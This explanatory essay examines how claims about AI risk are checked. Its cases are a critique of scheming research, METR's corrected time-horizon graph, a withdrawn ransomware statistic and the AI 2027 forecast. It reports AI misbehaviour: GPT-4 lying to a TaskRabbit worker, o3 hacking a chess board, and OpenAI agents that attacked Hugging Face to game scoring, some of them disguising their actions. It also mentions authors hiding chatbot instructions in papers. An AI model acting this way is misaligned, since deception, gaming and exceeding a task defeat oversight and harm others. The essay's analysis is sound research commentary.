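In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents examine their dispute together under agreed rules, to find out why people disagree about AI risk. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organization such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning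 the answer would probably have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

These 22 people, at least, still disagreed after hearing the other side, and much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics saw about a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the worried group saw about a 40% chance.

### Leaving peer review

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Peer review can also be poor. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and many academics hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, another leading conference, responded by expanding its rules to condemn the practice. It also had to ban authors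 from hiding instructions in their papers telling chatbots to write a favourable review.

The case against leaving peer review rests partly on researchers' reasons for leaving it. They told David Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. None of these reasons implies that reviewers would have nothing to teach them. Krueger also wrote that some claims popular on LessWrong, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents", lead established academics to dismiss its users as overconfident beginners. The people best able to find errors in a result posted there may therefore never read it, even if it is sound.

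Researchers can publish quickly and still go through peer review. They post many AI papers as preprints on the day they submit them to a conference, so the main burden of review is the time spent writing and revising. That time is well spent on a claim that people will cite for years, such as the claim that AI models scheme, but it may not be worth it for a measurement that the next model will make obsolete.

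### Scheming models and signing apes

In July 2025, twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined the evidence for AI scheming and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025, *Lessons from a Chimp*). A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers recorded such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for success with his own chimpanzee, went through recordings of every session and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without knowing it. Funding collapsed after he published his results in 1979.

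Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too much on anecdotes. Their example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI never published the full exchange, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

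Critics also complain that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one study of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The models did, but they may simply have been following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although a model might have just played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the hacking claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

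They also argue that a model's behaviour in a test often seems threatening because of the story around the test. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and readers find this alarming. It might waver in the same way if researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then said another was better, but nobody would be alarmed. Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "knows". One study reported that models often know when someone is evaluating them, but it had asked models to classify transcripts of conversations, which a model could do without knowing whether it was being evaluated itself.

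Summerfield and colleagues tried to answer their critics in advance. One objection is that researchers are really worried about future models. They reply that paper titles refer to present ones. Another is that a single case is enough when the worst outcome is catastrophic. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repeated wrong calls can show which. They concede that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so some early, rough reports are justified.

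The second reply is only partly convincing. One well-documented transcript proves that a model can deceive under some conditions, and a company deciding whether to add a safeguard may need no more than that. But someone who claims that models tend to deceive has to show how often they do. Caution also doesn't require a lower standard of evidence, because a company can act on a small chance of disaster without anyone pretending that the chance is large.

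The critique says that none of the primary studies it quotes as evidence of scheming appeared to have passed formal peer review, but one of them, on unfaithful reasoning, had appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. The time between claim and criticism varied widely. OpenAI had published the CAPTCHA story in March 2023, more than two years before the critique, although Mitchell had questioned it in the meantime. When the critique came out, Apollo's best-known paper on scheming was seven months old, and Anthropic's study of models that blackmail an employee was only a few weeks old.

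Researchers later produced some of the evidence the critics wanted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo counted covert actions across more than 180 test environments instead of presenting a few striking transcripts. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a case that no one had scripted.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The incident at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 26 August, about six weeks later, OpenAI published its own account, and three outsiders jointly published another. The outsiders were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. METR and Redwood staff therefore contributed to a single review. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over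 three visits.

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. They established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

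Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and some of them joined after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The explanation that models merely follow instructions fits this case much less well than it fits the sandbagging study. It is still unclear whether the behaviour should be called scheming, since the agents were pursuing a high score on a task that people had set, and a definition that requires a secret long-term aim might exclude it.

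The repeated visits improved the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After reading the first draft, it invited the reviewers back so they could ask how it had assembled the data, and after reading the second, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Until their last visit, the reviewers had mistaken an agent's name, which appeared throughout the messages, for a phase of a project.

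The reviewers could not verify everything. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's internal inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded some earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which the company had described at a security conference. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their work does not confirm it. They had too much material to read themselves and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised its actions on a small scale.

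OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It could also remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the arrangement. The three stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted they had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had influenced some judgements during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

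A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has legal powers to obtain evidence and decides what to publish. Its full investigations usually take a year or more, so this check would be stronger but slower. METR itself has called for outsiders to examine causes, including whether particular training runs taught the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggested that basic facts from narrower inquiries could be published sooner.

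The right to remove information mattered more in a later case, when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's statement that "some of the key findings" behind its conclusions about risk "were redacted". Readers therefore had to trust METR for part of the evidence.

### The ransomware figure

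Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two researchers from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security wrote *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper dated 10 April 2025 (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They claimed in the subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks are "AI-driven". In the text, as quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, they attributed 80.83% of recorded attacks in 2024 to criminals "utilizing AI". That is a weaker claim, because a gang that used a chatbot to translate its emails would count even if AI played no part in the attack itself.

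The stronger version of the claim spread. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) announced in the second quarter that 80% of attacks were "now powered by AI". On 11 September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that the statistic wasn't theoretical and came from comprehensive real-world data. That month, Rosenquist (2025) repeated it in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, on a network of security blogs, and linked to the paper. Both sites serve people who work in security, so the figure had already reached a skilled audience.

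The public challenge came in the last week of October, more than six months after the paper's date. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, noted on 30 October that none of the US government advisories the paper cited as evidence mentioned AI. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing nearly all the major ones as using AI. The paper also included Emotet among them, malicious software that he said had been defunct for years. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that firms that investigate attacks keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated.

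MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, apparently within days. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that widespread criticism had forced the withdrawal. The school also gave its accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Beaumont showed that the 80% figure had no support, but he did not measure the true share. He also went too far in writing that ransomware made with generative AI "is not a thing". Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal with few technical skills had used its Claude model to develop ransomware and sell it to others, though this one case does not support the 80% figure.

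### A mistake in the most famous graph

METR's best-known graph shows how long a task an AI model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each software task takes a skilled person, have the model attempt it several times, and fit a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's estimated chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

At *t* = *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is its *50% time horizon*. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

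On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. A staff member explained in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (20 March 2026) that the software had set *h* and β partly to fit the results and partly to keep β small, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, so a flatter curve falls to a 50% success rate at a longer task length, and the model's time horizon came out too long. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had apparently been there since the first version of the graph in March 2025. METR did not name the person who found it.

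The largest published time horizon estimate, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12 after the correction. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gave the earlier figure. METR had added the model on 20 February, so the wrong estimate stood for eleven days. The change was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. The 95% confidence interval was 6 to nearly 98 hours before the correction and about 5 to 66 hours after it.

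METR then listed other weaknesses in its method. When the staff member altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures at easy tasks had been flattening the curve. This meant that a model could score lower by doing better on easy tasks. Leaving out tasks that METR had made public cut the figure to about 7 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the other times were estimates.

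Outsiders also tested the graph, because METR publishes its code and data. On LessWrong, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and a METR employee replied in the comments. A statistician who works with METR replied to another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and agreed with its author about how to calculate the horizon for 80% success.

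Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The pace of progress on these tasks is thus better established than any single model's score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* raises two broader objections that better curve-fitting can't answer: that METR drew its comparison group from a small and biased sample of its own peers, and that its tasks are unlike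 real work.

### What the successful checks shared

All four cases needed someone with the right skills to check the claim, and MIT Sloan, METR and OpenAI each responded in some way once that person appeared. Open data mattered less than one might expect. METR had published its data and code, yet its mistake apparently lasted almost a year. Critics of the ransomware paper couldn't see how attacks were classified as involving AI, but Beaumont knew the gangs himself, and anyone could read the government advisories. In the OpenAI case, checking depended almost entirely on the company's permission, because nobody else had the transcripts.

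The responses also differed in quality. MIT Sloan alerted readers that something was wrong with the paper by withdrawing it. METR explained what had gone wrong and gave the direction and size of the error, so people who had used the old figures could adjust them.

### How far corrections travel

METR's correction quickly reached people who follow its work closely. Two days later, Cotra (2026) used the new 12-hour figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though by then she worked at METR. The journalist Timothy Lee used it on 2 April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). He also gave the wide confidence interval, which readers of the graph could see only by moving the cursor over a dot, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

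The correction probably didn't travel as far as the graph, though nobody seems to have measured this. Witkin wrote that people had posted and reposted screenshots of the graph "to death" on X. The correction got a single line in METR's update log and a mention among other outputs in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's own page shows the current numbers, but screenshots taken before the correction still show the old ones.

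A garbled version of the statistics also circulated. According to MindStudio's *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, using the same slope for every model would raise METR's published figures by about 35%. METR's own numbers imply that this method lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 30%, to a little over 8 hours, but raises its 80% horizon by 37%, from about 70 minutes to 96. MindStudio may have applied a true statement about the 80% horizon to the better-known 50% horizon.

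Studies of other subjects suggest that corrections usually arrive late. In 2016, Chengcheng Shao and colleagues found that the sharing of fact-checks on Twitter typically lagged that of misinformation by 10 to 20 hours. In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported that reposts on X fell by nearly half once a post received a Community Note, a correction attached by volunteers, but by only about 12% over the post's whole life. Those two figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposting would have happened before the note arrived.

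Specialists miss corrections as well. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined more than 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited studies after they had been retracted, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Hao Peng and colleagues found in 2022 that public attention to flawed papers had mostly faded by the time journals retracted them.

The ransomware figure followed the same course. Sivesind's readers saw it seven weeks before the public challenge, and few of them would have had reason to look it up again. Early on, ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which found METR's trend more reliable than its individual scores, had a score of 3 and no comments. A check that largely supports a famous claim may spread even less than one that refutes it, because it is less surprising.

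## How was the AI 2027 forecast received, tested and revised?

On 3 April 2025 five people published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes every human at every task before the end of 2027. They included supporting papers and code, so critics could examine the forecast more closely than most.

### A story, five papers and a simulation

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, rewrote it to make it fun to read.

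In the story, OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies to help build better AI researchers, which then build even better ones. By autumn the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to continue. In one ending, the Americans race ahead to beat China, and AI eventually kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, they slow down and keep control of AI.

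Five supporting papers cover computing power, the date of the superhuman coder, the speed of progress after it, the goals AI systems might develop, and security. The paper on the date, by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, came with about 300 lines of code. The code picked a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculated when the superhuman coder would arrive, and repeated this many times to produce a range of dates.

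AI 2027 predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, and within a decade. It called the arrival of superintelligence by 2030 or so "strikingly plausible", but admitted that "much of this is guesswork". It expressed much more confidence in its forecast for 2025 and 2026 than in the rest, because after that AI would be speeding up AI research, making trends harder to extend.

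### Why the story was set in 2027

None of the authors thought AI was more likely than not to reach these levels by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They chose 2027 because it was their mode, the most likely year.

A forecast's most likely year (the mode) can be much earlier than its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 30%. The median is 2029, when the chance first passes 50%.

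AI 2027's authors gave one reason for the gap when a reader wrote an alternative scenario with a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If each has a 30% chance, none belongs in a story about the most likely course of events. But if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.7³), and any of them would delay AI.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group began drafting, but it moved to 2028 shortly before publication, partly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work. The group considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take a lot of time and change none of the lessons, so they noted the difference in a footnote. Alexander was more open about it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he subtitled *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

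### Who read it before release

Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, which lists about 80 of them. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Also listed are Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, two of the people forum users most often named when asked whose timelines they deferred to. Some reviewers saw only parts of the text, and the list doesn't show which parts each person read.

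The people listed as reviewers of AI 2027 did not necessarily endorse it. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, became one of its harshest critics. Steve Newman, another reviewer, later published a long objection to its account of how fast AI would improve. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario for raising important questions, but added that "nobody has a crystal ball".

The authors also hired FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to check their numbers by making its own estimates. FutureSearch's median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, while Lifland and Jurkovic's simulations gave 2027 or 2028. The paper showed all three forecasts in one graph, so readers could see how much the predicted date depended on who chose the inputs.

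After publication, the project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on something important. It also invited bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 that the scenario would prove less accurate than one Kokotajlo had written in 2021, odds that make sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning.

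### How it spread

A few weeks after releasing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published a round-up of reactions. It reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The team had also given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

People who already followed AI risk were the first to share AI 2027, when checking of the forecast had barely started. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Manuel described it as the best-researched scenario of its kind that he knew. He suggested sharing it with newcomers and sceptics, and also asked for good critiques.

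Podcasts brought AI 2027 to other communities. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* technology show Hard Fork and with Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. He and Lifland also spoke to Lawfare, which many national security lawyers follow. The guests discussing the forecast on all three programmes came from the same small group.

A few outsiders added knowledge of their own. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, both serious poker players, discussed on their podcast whether an AI could manipulate people as easily as the story suggests. Silver thought good players learn to resist it. Konnikova replied that resisting manipulation is easy in poker, where you know your opponent wants your money, and harder in life, where a stranger may want to cooperate. The authors enjoyed the argument but said their forecast didn't depend on it.

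Azeem Azhar, who writes about technology and economics, calculated that American tariffs could make an advanced data centre 15% to 17% more expensive. The forecast's authors answered that the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, growth offsets a 17% cost increase in about six weeks (ln 1.17 ÷ ln 4 = 0.11 years). Azhar's objection was well informed, but the added cost was too small to change the forecast unless tariffs also caused a recession.

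The scenario then reached people with no special interest in AI risk. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. That summer, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, released a video version that drew millions of views. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, listed the scenario and its supporting papers in a guide to AI resources. In Brussels, the Centre for Future Generations asked the team for informal feedback while preparing its own scenarios. These examples don't establish how many people believed the forecast.

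### What Chinese readers saw

The first Chinese article on AI 2027 appeared less than a day after the forecast's release. It ran on WeChat, then on the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. Its timeline of the story left out China, although the rivalry between China and the United States drives much of the plot.

Researchers who looked at nine Chinese items from the first few days found the same omission in several others. One video channel posted 46 minutes of the three-hour Patel interview with subtitles and stopped before the section on the race with China. One blogger did describe Chinese spies stealing OpenBrain's model, but left out the ending in which humans keep control, which made the scenario look more hopeless than it is. The most faithful summary had 24 views two weeks later. It was labelled science fiction, which may have made it safer to mention Taiwan and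 stolen models.

Several items gave the report's length as 76 pages, but it has 71. Separate readers would be unlikely to make the same mistake, so the writers were probably copying one another.

The website was accessible in China, so the cuts may have been self-censorship. The largest discussion, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, had about 155,000 views and was much less guarded. Many users complained that the authors had made China the villain. Others suspected that the aim was to influence American policy, or questioned the technical assumptions. People who read only the trimmed versions often didn't know that the original said anything about China they might object to.

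### A sloth with an abacus

The main technical argument was over how the simulation extended METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% time horizon, the length of task AI completes with 80% success, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025. They expected it to double in about 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought ten years.

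They gave a probability of roughly 40% to steady doubling, and about the same to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings on this curve take

*T* (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1.

As *n* grows, this total approaches 10*T*, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then, whatever its starting point.

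The table shows the time needed to reach Lifland's figure of ten years (20,000 working hours), before accounting for any help AI gives to AI research.

| Time horizon at the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the starting time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by more than 13 years if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, but by eight months if it follows the superexponential curve.

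Within weeks of publication, Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit and LessWrong, ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got mid-2026 as the most likely date, although the median moved to 2035. He joked that even a sloth with an abacus would reach AGI within a few years. The authors replied that they had built the curve quickly and roughly and never meant it for such a starting point, since progress would not have been superexponential that early.

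That reply is fair, because most approximations give silly answers outside their range, but Johnson's test also shows where the early dates came from. Under the superexponential assumption, the forecast date depended heavily on the assumed 10% and hardly at all on the measured starting point. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the superhuman coder would arrive after 51 months instead of 37. That 14-month delay is longer than the one caused by making today's AI 60 billion times worse. The original simulation varied many quantities at random but always kept this number at 10%.

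In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a much longer critique, the most thorough check the forecast received. He had expected to ignore the scenario until its predictions failed, but he changed his mind because it kept spreading and he had seen people base life decisions on it.

titotal found little support for the forecast's superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that long tasks need few new skills, so going from a week's work to a year's might be easier than going from an hour's to a week's. They also noted that METR's horizons had recently been doubling faster. titotal answered that a year-long project takes more experience than a week-long one, and that a year or two of faster doubling could be a one-off gain. He then fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon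 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

He also ran the simulation backwards, a check that didn't depend on opinions about the future. The simulation's formula for how much AI speeds up research failed this check because it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%.

The authors said they relied more on a second model. It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, and added time for the gaps between such tests and real work. The paper showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code never used it and ran instead on date ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves. At first titotal called this a falsehood, but he withdrew the word and apologized after finding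 the ranges in a table in the paper. He still thought most readers would assume that the curve had produced the dates, and Lifland agreed to explain it better.

### The wrong graph

The scenario's website showed a graph of rising time horizons that appeared to come from the model. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it online. Kokotajlo pointed out that a new AI system fitted the prediction, but said it was too early to be sure.

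No version of the model had produced that curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the figure in the model was 10%. The graph also left out two early data points that fitted badly and gave one AI system a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. When titotal asked about it, Lifland plotted runs of the simulation beside the graph and agreed that the curve didn't represent them. So people who had compared new systems with the curve, including two of the authors, had not been testing the forecast.

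The project paid titotal $500 for the errors he found. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, but they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They called their model the least bad one available and challenged others to do better. They first said the critique would not change their medians much, but later edited their reply to say that it might.

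In July 2025, Lifland moved his median estimate for the arrival of AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and a METR experiment in which AI tools had made experienced programmers slower.

Commenters argued about what the model was for. One reader complained that the authors had chosen the inputs to match their intuitions. He still gave some weight to the intuitions of people with good track records, but considered them a different kind of evidence from a measured trend. A defender replied that the authors had never derived their beliefs from the simulation, and had used it only to check that the story didn't contradict known trends. On the defender's account, the technical papers are legitimate but prove much less than they seem to.

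Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast depended on judgement as well as data. He hesitated because he feared readers outside the rationalist community would then think the forecast useless, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. People who had found the scenario through a podcast or a video needed the warning most, because readers inside the community mostly knew how such forecasts are made.

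### A speed-up of 250 times

Both titotal and Johnson examined only the forecast date of the superhuman coder. Newman criticized the forecast for the next step, from superhuman coder to superintelligence. AI 2027 estimated that this step would take humans working alone about a hundred years, but would take about one year with AIs doing the research. Newman calculated that this required a speed-up of roughly 250 times.

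His objection rests on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If some fraction *f* of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than 1/*f* times faster. To speed up research 250-fold, the parts that can't be sped up must make up less than 0.4% of the original work. A single task, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish, could exceed that share.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that by this stage of the scenario the AI systems are better than humans at every part of research, so no task remains that only humans can do. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold up the research. But he thought it plausible that much better researchers might get a hundred times more out of the same computers, because the best employees already use them far better than average ones do. The two men narrowed a vague dispute about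 speed to a question about computing power, but nobody had evidence that could settle it.

### Fiction or forecast

Marcus objected to the scenario format itself, calling AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" soon after it came out. He thought the future could go exactly that way, but that it was far more likely not to. He also complained that such stories help AI companies raise money by making AGI look imminent, and that the big podcasts had declined to let him reply.

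He is right on the first point, because a story with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of coming true in full (0.8²⁰). The authors agreed. In AXRP's August 2026 podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they had tried to choose the most likely outcome on the big questions, such as timing, misaligned AI and government involvement, and then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. On the *AI 2027* website, the AI Futures Project compares the exercise to a war game about Taiwan, which can be useful even though no war would follow its script.

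Marcus's argument counts against believing the story in every detail, but not against the forecast that superhuman AI may arrive within a few years. The argument is stronger when applied to readers, who may think the outcome more likely because the account of spies, leaked memos and frightened officials is so vivid.

### Later, then sooner

By the autumn of 2025 both main forecasters expected AGI later than they had in April.

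| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as an admission of defeat. He wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled, and that American policy had been built around a fantasy.

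Krishnan had some reason to complain, because the title *AI 2027* suggests that its authors expect AI in 2027, and the main correction to that impression was in a footnote. But the authors had not changed their minds as much as he and Marcus suggested, since their median forecasts had been later than 2027 from the beginning.

Marcus also replaced one overconfident reading with another. He wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and "never was". He was entitled to doubt it, but he gave no probability and no model that others could check. He was more accurate when he wrote that Kokotajlo now thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. A median of 2030 does put the chance of AGI before 2030 a little below one half, but that is still high enough to worry about.

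On 22 November, the authors added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. When a reader suggested renaming the scenario, one author disliked the idea because it seemed to have downsides and to repeat what they had said from the start, but said they might have to do it.

The press covered the story after the AI Futures Project released a new model on 31 December. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity", and *Inc* told readers that he had predicted it for 2027. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) listed mistakes in these articles and in three other publications. Some implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Most compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one, and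 several credited Kokotajlo with results based on Lifland's settings.

These mistakes make a revision look much larger than it is. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, but comparing the old 2027 date with Lifland's new median of 2035 suggests a delay of eight years. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

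In April 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters moved their medians earlier again. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the people who read about the delay in January also heard about the reversal. The delay was easier to report because it made a simple and slightly comic story, while the reversal made sense only if the delay was explained first. A reader who saw only the January headlines would have thought that the forecasters had given up on short timelines.

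The longer history of Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts would have helped readers judge how much weight to give any single revision. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 by the time the scenario came out. Kokotajlo's moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Revisions of two or three years in either direction are small by comparison, and are to be expected from people who keep adjusting an uncertain estimate.

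### Keeping score

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The scenario begins in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32 months, so the events of early 2027 would begin around December 2027. The story would end in mid-2029 instead of December 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power to slow, and after allowing for that they put the whole sequence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

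The 65% figure comes from averaging the results within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then averaging across the categories. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less informative than predictions about what AI systems can do. That reason is sensible, and they deserve credit for choosing the less flattering number, but the spread between these figures shows that the data only loosely determine a single pace.

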